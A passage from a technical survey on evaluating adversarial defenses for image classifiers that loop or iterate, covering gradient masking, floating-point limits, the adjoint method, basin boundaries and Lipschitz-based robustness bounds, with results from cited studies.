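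This loop has a proven bound of $L_x/(1 - L_h)$, with $L_h$ estimated at about 0.0001. Because $L_h$ is so small, the bound is almost exactly $L_x$, so any guarantee depends on how sensitive a single encoding of the image is. The strong contraction mainly means that one pass is enough. On a collection of texture photographs, using three passes instead of one raised robust accuracy at 4/255 only from 45.98% to 46.69%.

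The defense gains much more from averaging predictions over randomly altered copies of the image. In the same setting, robust accuracy was 10.26% with one copy, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four, and then leveled off. The randomness makes the defense harder to evaluate. At the smaller limit of 1/255, averaging the attack's gradient over four draws instead of one lowered robust accuracy on the texture photographs from 34.28% to 28.72%. Liu and colleagues did not go beyond four draws in this test, so a stronger attack could probably lower accuracy further. Their version of AutoAttack used only its two PGD components and left out the gradient-free Square Attack.

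## How small gradients become wrong gradients

As the sign step in PGD shows, a gradient can become very small and still guide an attack. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, choose the direction of the step by a rule that covers other norms as well:

$$v_i = \underset{\|u\|_p \le 1}{\arg\max}\; u^{\top}\nabla_x L(x_i, y)$$

Among all vectors $u$ of length at most 1 in the chosen norm, the attack takes the one that increases the loss fastest. In the maximum norm this is the sign of the gradient, and in the Euclidean norm it is the gradient divided by its length. A loop that shrank every direction by the same factor would therefore not weaken PGD until the gradient became too small for the computer to represent.

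Some attacks depend on the gradient's length. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally uses the Adam optimizer, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a small constant, typically $10^{-8}$. Once the entries fall far below that constant, the attack's steps shrink with them.

Errors in direction also differ in how much they cost. If $g$ is the true gradient, a small sign step raises the loss by about

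$$\alpha\Big(\sum_{\text{right signs}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{\text{wrong signs}} |g_i|\Big)$$

With $g = (0.5,\ 0.001,\ -0.002)$, the correct step gains $0.503\alpha$, and a step with the last two signs wrong still gains $0.497\alpha$. An attack fails only when the signs are wrong for the entries that make up most of $\sum_i |g_i|$.

### Floating-point limits

Computers store a number as a sign, an exponent and a limited number of digits. In float32, the usual format for neural networks, the smallest positive number with full precision is $2^{-126}$, about $10^{-38}$. Below that, numbers lose digits until they reach $2^{-149}$, and anything much smaller becomes zero. The table shows a gradient entry that starts at 1 and halves at every step.

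| Format | Last step with full precision | First step at zero | Relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 14 | 25 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| float32 | 126 | 150 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| float64 | 1,022 | 1,075 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Some hardware settings replace all reduced-precision numbers with zero, so the float32 entry would vanish at step 127.

Few real purifiers shrink gradients this fast. The diffusion purifier that Liu and Wei measured compressed perturbations about fourfold in 200 steps. At that rate, a gradient would take about 14,000 steps to reach zero in float32.

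The entries of a gradient can vanish at different steps. In the earlier example with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the second entry is zero after 150 steps, while the first is still about $10^{-7}$. From then on, PGD changes only the first coordinate. An entry multiplied by 0.9 at each step never reaches zero in float32. Once it is down to four times the smallest positive float32 number, multiplying by 0.9 gives 3.6 times that number, which rounds back up to four.

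Attacks in the Euclidean norm fail sooner because computing the gradient's length involves squaring each entry. If a gradient halves at every step, its squared entries underflow to zero after 75 steps, so the computed length is zero even though the entries themselves are still nonzero and accurate.

Rounding can also flip the sign of a gradient entry that is far from underflowing. The matrix from the earlier example multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 0.9 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.5. Suppose the gradient at the end of the loop is (1, −1), but rounding has added $10^{-7}$ to its first entry. Half of that error lies along (1, 1), where it decays more slowly than the gradient. After 30 steps, the true gradient is about $(0.9, -0.9) \times 10^{-9}$ and the computed one is about $(3.1, 1.2) \times 10^{-9}$. The second entry has the wrong sign, even though the entries are 29 orders of magnitude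 above the limit for full precision.

In this example, the error exceeds the gradient at step 29. This happens at step 15 if the initial error is $5 \times 10^{-4}$, typical of float16, and at step 64 if it is $10^{-16}$. The example depends on the gradient having almost no component along the slow direction. A milder version of the problem is likely in an image with thousands of pixels, because the slow direction may barely involve some pixels. Rounding can flip the gradient's sign at those pixels, but they contribute little to the sum above.

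Three repairs address these numerical limits:

- **Loss scaling** multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass. Every gradient entry grows by the same factor, so a sign attack needs no later correction. A factor of $2^{100}$ moves the zero point in the float32 example from step 150 to step 250. The largest float16 number is 65,504, so scaling there gains only about 15 steps.
- **Float64** extends the range and reduces rounding error, provided that the program runs both the forward and the backward pass in it. Converting a finished float32 gradient to float64 restores nothing.
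- **Per-step renormalization** divides the gradient by its length after each backward step and keeps a running total of the logarithms. In a start-only loop, this keeps the overall scale in range for any number of steps. In an input-injected loop, the gradient is a sum of contributions from different steps, so the program must return them to a common scale before adding them.

Loss scaling and renormalization do not recover digits that rounding has already removed. None of the three helps if the Jacobians themselves are wrong.

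### Saturated outputs

The gradient can also be zero before it enters the loop. Most classifiers convert their scores $z$ into probabilities $p$ with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Its derivative with respect to the scores is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y$$

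where $y$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. When the model is almost certain of the correct label, $p$ is nearly equal to $y$. If rounding makes them exactly equal, the gradient is zero, and no amount of loss scaling will change that.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The classifiers had no defense and no loop. In one example, the scores for "marked" and "blank" were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of "blank" was about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which the computer rounded to zero, so the gradient was also zero. A similar-looking mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 had a nonzero gradient.

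That nonzero gradient can still point the wrong way. Once the scores differ by more than about 17, float32 rounds the larger probability to exactly 1. The derivative for the correct label becomes zero, while the derivative for the wrong label stays positive. The gradient then directs the attack only to raise the wrong label's score, although lowering the correct label's score would be equally useful. The wrong label's derivative also becomes zero at a difference of roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats very small numbers. In the ballot example, float64 would have kept the wrong label's derivative but still lost the correct label's, because it rounds the larger probability to 1 at a difference of about 37.

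Mahmood and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. A 20-layer ResNet trained only on clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step on all 1,000. A smaller convolutional network had zero gradients on all 500 marked bubbles but on none of the blank ones, and a linear classifier had no zero gradients. Starting the attack from a random nearby image does not reliably help, because zero gradients are so common that they can recur after the first step.

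They then replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two scores. The derivative of this difference with respect to the scores always has entries of 1 and −1, however confident the model is. The table gives robust accuracy for each loss under the same automatic version of PGD. At a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image.

| Model and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
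|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

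No model can be robust when the attacker can replace the whole image, so the nonzero figures in the last column must come from failed attacks. At 4/255, the first ResNet-20's gradients were also zero, but neither loss produced an adversarial example, even in the better attack.

In a looping defense, the score difference fixes the gradient only at the readout. That gradient must still pass back through the loop, where units can also saturate. In float32, $\tanh(u)$ rounds to 1 when $u$ is above about 9, and its computed slope is then exactly zero.

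### The adjoint method

Some loops are numerical solutions of a differential equation, $dh/dt = f(h, t)$. Ordinary backpropagation through the solver stores every intermediate state, which can take too much memory. The adjoint method keeps only the final state and solves a second equation backward in time for the gradient $a(t) = \partial L/\partial h(t)$:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right)^{\top} a$$

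This equation needs the Jacobian at every earlier state, so the method also runs the original equation backward to reconstruct those states. DiffPure used a version for equations with random noise. *DiffAttack* explains that this version joins the image and the gradient into one larger system and solves for both together.

With exact calculations, the adjoint method would give the exact gradient of the continuous equation. In practice, the method has several sources of error, and contraction makes two of them worse.

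One source of wrong gradients is a method that reconstructs earlier states by running the process backward. A process that contracts forward in time expands when it runs backward. Over 10 units of time, $dh/dt = -h$ shrinks differences by a factor of about 22,000. Running it backward magnifies an error of 0.000001 in the final state to 0.022 in the starting state, and over 20 units to 485. The gradient of this linear equation would be unaffected because its Jacobian is the same everywhere. But a neural network's Jacobian depends on the state, and the method may evaluate it at states that the defense never visited.

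The solver's tolerance can also make small gradients wrong. Solvers commonly accept a step if the estimated error is below an absolute tolerance plus a fraction of the value itself. If the absolute tolerance is $10^{-5}$ and a gradient entry is $10^{-7}$, the solver can accept an error 100 times as large as the entry, which may reverse the entry's sign. Multiplying the loss by a million would help by raising the gradient above the tolerance, since the adjoint equation is linear in $a$, but it would not fix badly reconstructed states.

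A third problem arises even without contraction, because the defense runs a finite number of solver steps instead of solving the continuous equation exactly. Suppose a defense applies one forward Euler step of size 1.5 to $dh/dt = -h$. The result is $h - 1.5h = -0.5h$, so its derivative is −0.5. The derivative of the exact solution is $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22, so the two have opposite signs. A similar mismatch occurs in equilibrium models whose forward solver has not converged.

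### Direct gradients against diffusion purifiers

Lee and Kim compared attacks that used the adjoint method or BPDA with attacks that backpropagated directly through the defense. Backpropagating through DiffPure's full loop took too much memory, so they computed gradients through a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. The defense itself still ran in full. They did the same for GDMP, another diffusion purifier. The table also includes ADP, which purifies images with Langevin sampling, and DISCO, which reconstructs them with a learned function. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

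| Defense | Original attack gradient | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

Attacks using the surrogate's approximate gradients left DiffPure's robust accuracy more than 27 percentage points lower than attacks using the adjoint method, whose gradients are exact in theory. Lee and Kim attribute the adjoint method's weakness to its numerical solver. The surrogate also has fewer random steps, so this comparison alone does not isolate solver error. But Du and colleagues later got a similar result with exact gradients through the full-length loop, so the length of the loop was not the main obstacle.

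### SODEF

SODEF, the stable neural ODE meant to make perturbations die out before the readout, shows a similar pattern. With AutoAttack, Lee and Kim measured 57.76% robust accuracy using adjoint gradients and 49.28% using direct gradients. The classifier without SODEF scored 53.69%, so the defense appears to add about four points when the attack uses adjoint gradients and to remove about four when it uses direct ones. SODEF's training favors contraction, which would make the backward reconstruction less stable, but the comparison does not show which error weakened the adjoint attack.

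Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, later tested SODEF on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. They attacked the defended model directly and also transferred attacks, calculating perturbations on the classifier alone and then applying them to the version with SODEF. In the worst-case columns, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all nine attacks.

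| Base classifier | AutoAttack on SODEF | Transferred PGD attack | Worst case with SODEF | Worst case without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAAT, ResNet-18 | 59.05% | 52.94% | 50.67% | 51.01% |
| DAJAT, ResNet-18 | 64.11% | 54.60% | 52.95% | 52.45% |
| TRADES-AWP, WideResNet | 64.46% | 57.66% | 56.05% | 56.12% |

The attack that ignored SODEF outperformed the one that tried to differentiate through it by 6 to 10 points. In the worst case, SODEF changed robust accuracy by half a point or less, so it was not a useful defense, but it was also less harmful than Lee and Kim's figures suggest.

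Kulkarni and Weng also ran the gradient-free Square Attack against the second model. It left 59.54% robust accuracy, compared with 64.11% for AutoAttack, which they take as evidence of gradient masking. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it should have done at least as well, and differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Another gradient-free attack, RayS, was much weaker and left 82.06%. A longer AutoAttack with more restarts provides better evidence of masking. It reduced robust accuracy from 64.11% to 55.09%, whereas for the same classifier without SODEF, the longer attack changed the result by only 0.05 points.

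### Adaptive step sizes

Many solvers adjust their step sizes as they run. A typical solver computes each step with two formulas of different accuracy and estimates the error from the difference between the results. If the estimate is too large, the solver repeats the step with a smaller size. The step sizes therefore depend on the image, and a small change in a pixel can alter them.

The solver keeps its error small, but it does not control how quickly that error changes with the input. Its output can therefore be accurate while its slope is wrong, as with the earlier function $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$. A looser tolerance allows larger errors, and so larger disturbances in the gradient.

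The network of Huang and colleagues, SONet, shows that such masking can occur without strong contraction. Each of its blocks has two sets of variables, $x$ and $z$, which follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^{\top}z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z)$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function applied to each entry and $\gamma$ is a small damping constant. Without $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, the equations are linear, and their matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that its transpose equals its negative. The solution then only rotates or reflects the combined vector $(x, z)$. With one variable of each kind and $W = 1$, for instance, the point $(x, z)$ moves around a circle. Every singular value of the combined map is 1, and a gradient keeps its full length on the way back.

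The real network includes $\sigma$ and some damping, so its lengths can change, but nothing in the design forces strong contraction.

SOBlock replaces only the first layer of a ResNet with such a block. Its robust accuracy was 62.35% under PGD but lower under SPSA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. It classified 91.57% of clean test images correctly, compared with 76.29% for the adversarially trained network, so when tested only with PGD, it appeared more accurate than that network on both clean and attacked images.

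The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients through the solver, so these gradients cannot have been useless. Its objective uses score differences, which avoids softmax saturation. PGD's cross-entropy gradient may have become so small that solver errors overwhelmed it, while the score-difference gradient remained larger than those errors.

### Exploding gradients and chaotic loops

A gradient that doubles at every step exceeds the largest float32 number, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, after 128 steps. The program then stores it as infinity, and later operations such as subtracting infinity from infinity produce NaN (not a number). Renormalization prevents this overflow, but a very large gradient can be useless even when it is computed correctly.

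For example, a loop might repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the integer part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. After 20 steps, the derivative is $2^{20}$, about a million, at almost every starting point. It is always positive, so PGD would always raise the input when trying to raise the output. But the output runs through its whole range each time the input rises by about 0.000001. The gradient correctly describes the output only within one of these intervals, and a typical attack step of 2/255 crosses more than 8,000 of them.

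This loop is chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow exponentially while the state stays bounded. The usual measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run limit of the largest finite-time exponent. A positive value indicates chaos.

Hill and colleagues proposed chaos as one reason their purifier works. Their defense applies 1,500 Langevin steps to the image, passes the result to an ordinary classifier, and averages the scores over 150 purified copies. On CIFAR-10, it classified 84.12% of clean images correctly and kept 54.90% robust accuracy at 8/255 against BPDA with averaged gradients. With 100 or fewer Langevin steps, it gave almost no protection.

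Hill and colleagues varied the strength of the noise in the Langevin step and found that the exponent was just above zero at the strength the defense uses. Less noise made the images oversaturated, and more noise made them grainy. They argue that informative gradients cannot pass through a chaotic transformation, because it magnifies every change from one attack step to the next.

How much this matters depends on the size of the exponent. Over 1,500 steps, an exponent of 0.001 per step magnifies a difference about 4.5 times, and an exponent of 0.01 magnifies it over 3 million times. The exponent of such a process can also be negative, although Hill and colleagues argue that it cannot. For example, on a bowl-shaped energy surface, small Langevin steps with the same noise bring all states closer together.

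Their other explanation is that long sampling erases information about the starting image. This is compatible with chaos. A small change to the image may lead to a very different result for one fixed sequence of noise, yet barely affect the distribution of results over all possible sequences. The averaged scores could then be stable even though each path is chaotic.

A defense is very hard to attack with gradients when the derivatives along individual random paths are large but mostly cancel in the average. Suppose these derivatives are around a million, positive or negative, and their true average is 1. Averaging 15 random draws leaves a typical error of about 260,000, and reducing the error to 1 would take about a trillion draws. A failed attack would therefore be weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist.

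The 54.90% figure is inconclusive because BPDA avoids the loop's Jacobians. Lee and Kim halved the robust accuracy of ADP, which also uses Langevin sampling, by replacing BPDA with direct gradients. But ADP may be less chaotic than the longer loop, so the same attack might not work as well there.

Short Langevin loops can also mislead attacks. Two earlier energy-based defenses used about 10 steps, and their developers tested them with gradients through the whole loop. Hill and colleagues found that a PGD attack on the classifier alone was as strong as attacking through the loop, or much stronger. They suggest that second derivatives may be the cause, since each Langevin step already contains a derivative of the energy and backpropagation differentiates it again. A small positive exponent has little time to take effect in 10 steps.

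### What DiffAttack measured

*DiffAttack* infers vanishing or exploding gradients from the depth of diffusion purifiers, in which hundreds of denoising steps, each through a network with tens of layers, add up to thousands of layers. But the paper reports no gradient norms, and depth alone does not determine them. A denoising step changes the image only slightly, so its Jacobian can stay close to the identity.

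Its remedy is an additional loss at intermediate steps. Let $x_t$ be the image at noise level $t$ while the purifier is adding noise, and $x'_t$ the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The attack maximizes

$$L_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

where $d$ is a distance, $\alpha(t)$ weights the noise levels and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second term. That term pushes the denoised images away from their noisy counterparts. Its gradient has a shorter path back to the input than the classifier's, so it should suffer less from vanishing.

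The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 46.88%, compared with 70.64% under the adjoint method. But it also replaced adjoint gradients with direct backpropagation through the full loop, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the new intermediate loss. With that loss given a small weight, $\lambda = 0.1$, robust accuracy was 54.69%, which is still two-thirds of the total reduction. With $\lambda = 10$, it was 53.12%. Lee and Kim's attack reduced robust accuracy to 46.84% without any intermediate loss, so better gradients probably account for most of the improvement.

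The other experiments can also be interpreted in more than one way. Spreading the additional loss over all noise levels worked better than applying it only to the first or last third. This is consistent with intermediate guidance helping, but it does not measure how much gradient survives. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 12.46% with 50 diffusion steps to 28.13% with 150, then fell to 26.83% with 200. *DiffAttack* attributes the low accuracy with short loops to gradients being easier to calculate. Liu and Wei's results suggest another cause, since purifiers with fewer steps compress perturbations less.

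The memory problem, by contrast, is well documented. For a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary backpropagation needed about 39 gigabytes for 20 diffusion steps, and 30 steps did not fit on a 49-gigabyte graphics card. Gradient checkpointing, which Du and colleagues also used, reduced this to less than 3 gigabytes for 20 steps and about 4 for 1,000. With 1,000 steps, each gradient took 86 seconds to compute. These memory and time requirements explain why earlier evaluations relied on approximations, whether or not the gradients had vanished.

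*DiffAttack* also gives indirect evidence that the gradients had not vanished. Against the same purifier, the gradient-free attacks SPSA and Square Attack left robust accuracy at 83.37% and 82.81%. The gradient-based attack left it about 36 points lower, which would be hard to explain if the gradients contained little useful information.

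## Why a small gradient does not mean a distant decision boundary

An attack succeeds if it moves the image across the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. In a looping defense, extra steps can keep shrinking the gradient without moving the boundary.

### Contraction everywhere leaves one fixed point

By the contraction mapping theorem, if a step maps a closed region into itself and is a contraction there, the region contains exactly one fixed point, and the loop converges to it from every starting state in the region. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two CIFAR-10 images are at most about 55 apart in Euclidean distance. A start-only loop that multiplies every distance by at most 0.9 leaves any two of them at most 0.0015 apart after 100 steps and 0.00000004 apart after 200. By then the states for a cat image and a truck image are practically identical, and no ordinary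 readout can distinguish them.

*Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) describes the same collapse in recurrent networks. If such a network is a contraction, any spread of starting states shrinks to a single point, so a system with several fixed points, a repeating cycle or chaos cannot be a contraction over the whole region. Pascanu and colleagues point out that training penalties that keep the recurrent weights small can leave the network with one attractor, and any information put into the network then dies out exponentially.

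Input-injected loops avoid the problem because each image changes the loop's step and therefore its fixed point. A start-only loop can classify images only if it stops before the differences between them disappear or if it has several basins of attraction.

Stopping the loop early does not make the gradient a better guide to distance. Suppose the step is $F(u) = 0.9u$ and the readout labels the final state by its sign. For an input of 0.1, the derivative of the final state with respect to the input is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50. The boundary is at 0 in both cases, so an attacker needs to change the input by 0.1. The loop shrinks the attacker's change and the state's distance from the readout's threshold by the same factor.

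### More steps do not move a basin boundary

Running the loop for longer cannot move an image from one basin to another, because a state and its successor always end at the same attractor. If the readout gives each attractor a label, and the loop runs long enough for the image to settle, the label depends only on the basin in which the image started. Each extra step then brings the states within a basin closer together and reduces the gradient there, but it doesn't change how far any image is from the edge of its basin.

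A map with a single variable shows this:

$$T(x) = 1.25x - 0.25x^3, \qquad T'(x) = 1.25 - 0.75x^2$$

The map has stable fixed points at 1 and −1, where the derivative is 0.5, and an unstable one at 0, where the derivative is 1.25. Positive inputs up to about 2.2 converge to 1, and negative inputs down to about −2.2 converge to −1. If the readout uses the sign of the final state, the decision boundary in this range is at 0 for any number of steps. The table gives the derivative of the final state with respect to the input.

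| Steps | Input 0.1 | Input 0.8 | Input 0, on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.003 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 87 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 70,000 |

Starting from $x = 0.1$, the derivative first grows, because the map stretches distances wherever $x$ is between about −0.58 and 0.58. It peaks at 4.4 after nine steps, then shrinks, halving with every step once the state is near 1. After 50 steps the gradients at 0.1 and 0.8 are both negligible, even though 0.8 is eight times as far from the boundary as 0.1.

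Ranking inputs by gradient size is also unreliable when the number of steps differs. After 50 steps, the gradient at 0.8 is about 7,000 times smaller than the gradient at 0.1, but 13 more steps make the gradient at 0.1 just as small. Differences in gradient size between two defenses, or between two settings of the same defense, can therefore reflect the number of steps more than robustness.

Dividing the score by the length of its gradient does not solve the problem. This estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the score as a straight line, and Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, call the result the linear robustness radius. If the final state serves as the score, the true distance for the input 0.1 is 0.1, however many steps the loop runs. The estimate is also 0.1 before the loop starts, but it rises to 0.17 after 10 steps, 46 after 20 and 50 billion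 after 50.

No formula that uses only the loop's Jacobian could do better, because the Jacobian does not contain a length scale. Replacing the map with $1.25x - 2500x^3$ shrinks all distances by a factor of 100, which moves the stable fixed points to 0.01 and −0.01. An input of 0.001 now has exactly the derivatives that 0.1 had before, but it is 100 times closer to the boundary.

The basin argument has two limits in practice. The first is that the boundary can move while the loop is still settling. If the readout's threshold is at 0.5 instead of 0, the boundary is at 0.5 with no loop, 0.059 after 10 steps and 0.006 after 20. An input of 0.55 starts only 0.05 from the boundary and ends more than 0.5 from it, a real gain that comes almost entirely from the early steps. (Inputs between 0 and 0.5 change their label in the process, so this is an improvement only if the new label is the correct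 one.)

The second limit is that the basins do not determine the label when a loop stops well before it converges. The label then depends on the state at the stopping time. Kuehn and Wöhrer note that a neural ODE can give two inputs different labels even if the path from one passes through the other.

### Local stability and distance

Researchers face the same difficulty when predicting whether a physical or ecological system will recover from a shock. Eigenvalues at an equilibrium show whether the system recovers from tiny disturbances and how fast. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) gives an example of three systems with identical local stability but very different abilities to withstand a larger push. It also warns against using the size of the basin alone, since an equilibrium can sit close to the edge of a large basin. The same distinction matters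 for adversarial examples, because an attacker looks for the nearest decision boundary in any direction.

Basin size and local stability can move in opposite directions. *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations* (2023) describes a class of systems whose basin is largest exactly where the equilibrium loses its local stability. Some basins also have fractal edges, and *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) explains that these make basins difficult to measure by sampling. Together, these papers show that strong contraction at a fixed point places no general limit on how close the boundary can be. None of them is about classifiers, so how common such basins are in looping defenses remains unknown from this work.

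### What an attack can still do with a tiny gradient

In the one-variable loop, the derivative at 0.1 is tiny but has the correct sign, so PGD lowers the input and crosses the boundary within a few steps.

An attack that estimates the gradient from small test changes would do worse. After 50 steps, changing the input from 0.1 to 0.09 changes the final state by less than a trillionth. Float32 rounds that difference away, so the estimated gradient is zero. A gradient-free attack that tries large changes, such as 0.15, would succeed at once.

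With a second variable, even a correct gradient can point away from the nearest boundary. Suppose $x$ follows the same map, $y$ shrinks by 10% at each step, and the score is $x + 0.001y$ in the final state. From $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0$, the gradient after 50 steps is

$$\left(2 \times 10^{-11},\ 5 \times 10^{-6}\right)$$

The gradient points almost exactly along $y$, although the nearest boundary is 0.1 away along $x$. With a Euclidean limit of 0.2, PGD moves almost entirely along $y$ and fails. With a maximum-norm limit of 0.2, the sign step moves both variables equally and PGD succeeds. The gradient is exact in both cases, but the model looks robust only under the Euclidean limit.

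### Expansion near decision boundaries

The loop's derivative nearly vanishes inside a basin but is large near the basin's edge. In the one-variable loop, the inputs 0.0001 and −0.0001 end almost 2 apart after 50 steps, about 10,000 times their original distance. More generally, if two inputs a distance $d$ apart end a distance $D$ apart, the loop's Jacobian must have a spectral norm of at least $D/d$ somewhere on the line between them. A loop that sends nearby inputs to well-separated attractors must therefore expand distances somewhere near the boundary.

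Storm and colleagues saw this pattern when they mapped the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent across the inputs of trained networks. In their task with points in a plane, the two classes met along a circle. Deep networks with few neurons per layer had ridges of high exponents along this circle, separating a basin-like region for each class. The direction of greatest stretching ran straight across the ridges, which became sharper with more layers. Training determines how strong the stretching becomes, because the output has to change by about 1 across the gap between neighboring training points from opposite classes.

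A network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each, which classified handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy, showed a similar pattern. The exponents were very small or negative at the centers of the ten groups of digits and larger between the groups. The network was also more likely to mislabel test images with higher exponents. Along the path of an attack that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent was low at the start, rose near the decision boundary and then fell again. A gradient measured only at the original 9 would not have revealed the sensitive region near the boundary.

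Kuehn and Wöhrer's first example is closer to a looping defense than these networks are, because it applies the same update 100 times. They trained this neural ODE, and a second one whose weights change four times during the run, to separate two interlocking crescents of points. In both, a ridge of high exponents was shaped like the decision boundary. The ridge did not match the boundary exactly, because the exponents describe only the loop, not the final linear layer that helps determine the label.

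Near the decision boundary, the first network stretched small differences in every direction, while the second stretched them in one direction and compressed them in the other. Kuehn and Wöhrer also retrained the first network with a penalty on large exponents over the whole run. This lowered the exponents almost everywhere but hardly changed the classification regions, because the final layer compensated. The result is direct evidence, although only from a two-dimensional toy problem, that sensitivity inside a loop can fall with little change in the boundary.

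### When there is no ridge

High exponents don't reliably mark a boundary either. In Storm and colleagues' experiments, the ridges faded as the layers became wider, even though the networks still separated the classes. A wide layer can spread the inputs over so many dimensions that the last layer can separate them without extra stretching near the boundary.

Panahi and colleagues worked out exactly when a ridge should appear in an idealized problem. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points, all clouds have the same width, and all classes are equally common. For two classes, the best possible classifier assigns the probability

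$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha r}}, \qquad \|\nabla p(x)\| = \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right)$$

where $r$ is the signed distance from the boundary, and $\alpha$ is the distance between the centers of the clouds divided by their variance. The gradient is largest on the boundary and falls steadily on both sides. In this case a smaller gradient does mean a more distant boundary, but turning it into a number requires knowing $\alpha$. A gradient of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ corresponds to a distance of 7.7 if $\alpha$ is 2 and to a distance of 0.1 if $\alpha$ is 200.

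The ridge can disappear if the derivative is taken one step earlier in the network, at the score before it is converted to a probability. With cross-entropy training, the best such score is $\alpha r$, whose gradient has length $\alpha$ everywhere. If training instead minimizes the squared difference between this score and a target of 1 or −1, the best score is $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$, whose gradient has a ridge again. Both scores have the same decision boundary. Whether there is a ridge therefore depends on the loss used in training and on where in the network the derivative is taken.

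With three or more classes, sensitivity can have a local minimum on the boundary. For three equally spaced clouds, the two leading classes have the same probability $a$ on the boundary between them, and $a$ ranges from 1/3, where all three classes meet, to almost 1/2. Where $a$ is below about 0.379, moving perpendicular to the boundary in either direction increases sensitivity. Above that value, sensitivity peaks on the boundary as before. In a small trained network, sensitivity had a minimum on the boundary at $a = 0.35$ and a maximum at $a = 0.40$, as the theory predicts. These minima are shallow, since sensitivity on the boundary never falls below two-thirds of the highest value possible in this model. They make ridges of high sensitivity unreliable for locating boundaries, but gradients do not vanish there.

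The largest stretching inside a network may be unrelated to the label. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two internal features where the readout uses only the first. The stretching that affects the readout falls from 1 on the boundary to 0.42 at a distance of 1, while the total stretching rises from 1.01 to 2.04. They also trained a small network with cross-entropy on two crescents, and for 19% of 4,813 test points, its internal features were more sensitive at the point itself than at the nearest point on the boundary. A loop's exponents can therefore mislead in both directions unless the calculation includes the readout.

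### A bound over the whole region

A gradient can prove that an image is safe if it stays small everywhere the attacker can reach. Let $g(x)$ be the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. On a straight path from the image $x_0$ to the altered image $x_0 + \delta$, the margin can fall by at most the largest gradient on the path times the length of $\delta$. The rival therefore cannot win within a ball of radius $R$ as long as

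$$\|\delta\|_p < \min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\ R\right), \qquad L = \max_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g(x)\|_q$$

The exponents of the two norms satisfy $1/p + 1/q = 1$. If the attacker's limit is on the maximum norm, the gradient's length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the limit is Euclidean, the gradient's length is Euclidean too. $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the margin to the change in input that produces it, anywhere in the ball.

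In the one-variable loop with 50 steps, the input 0.1 has a margin of about 1. Within a radius of 0.099, which stops just short of the boundary, the largest derivative is about 0.003, so the formula guarantees safety over the full radius, almost the true distance. A radius of 0.2 includes the boundary, where the derivative is 70,000, and the guaranteed distance drops to 0.000014. Both guarantees are correct, but an estimate from the gradient at 0.1 alone would put the boundary 50 billion away.

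Finding $L$ for a real network is hard. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation of $L$ in the worst case. Their exact method took about 69 seconds on average for networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and they do not expect it to work for the largest image classifiers.

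### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate $L$ by sampling. Their CLEVER score uses the following procedure for each image and rival class:

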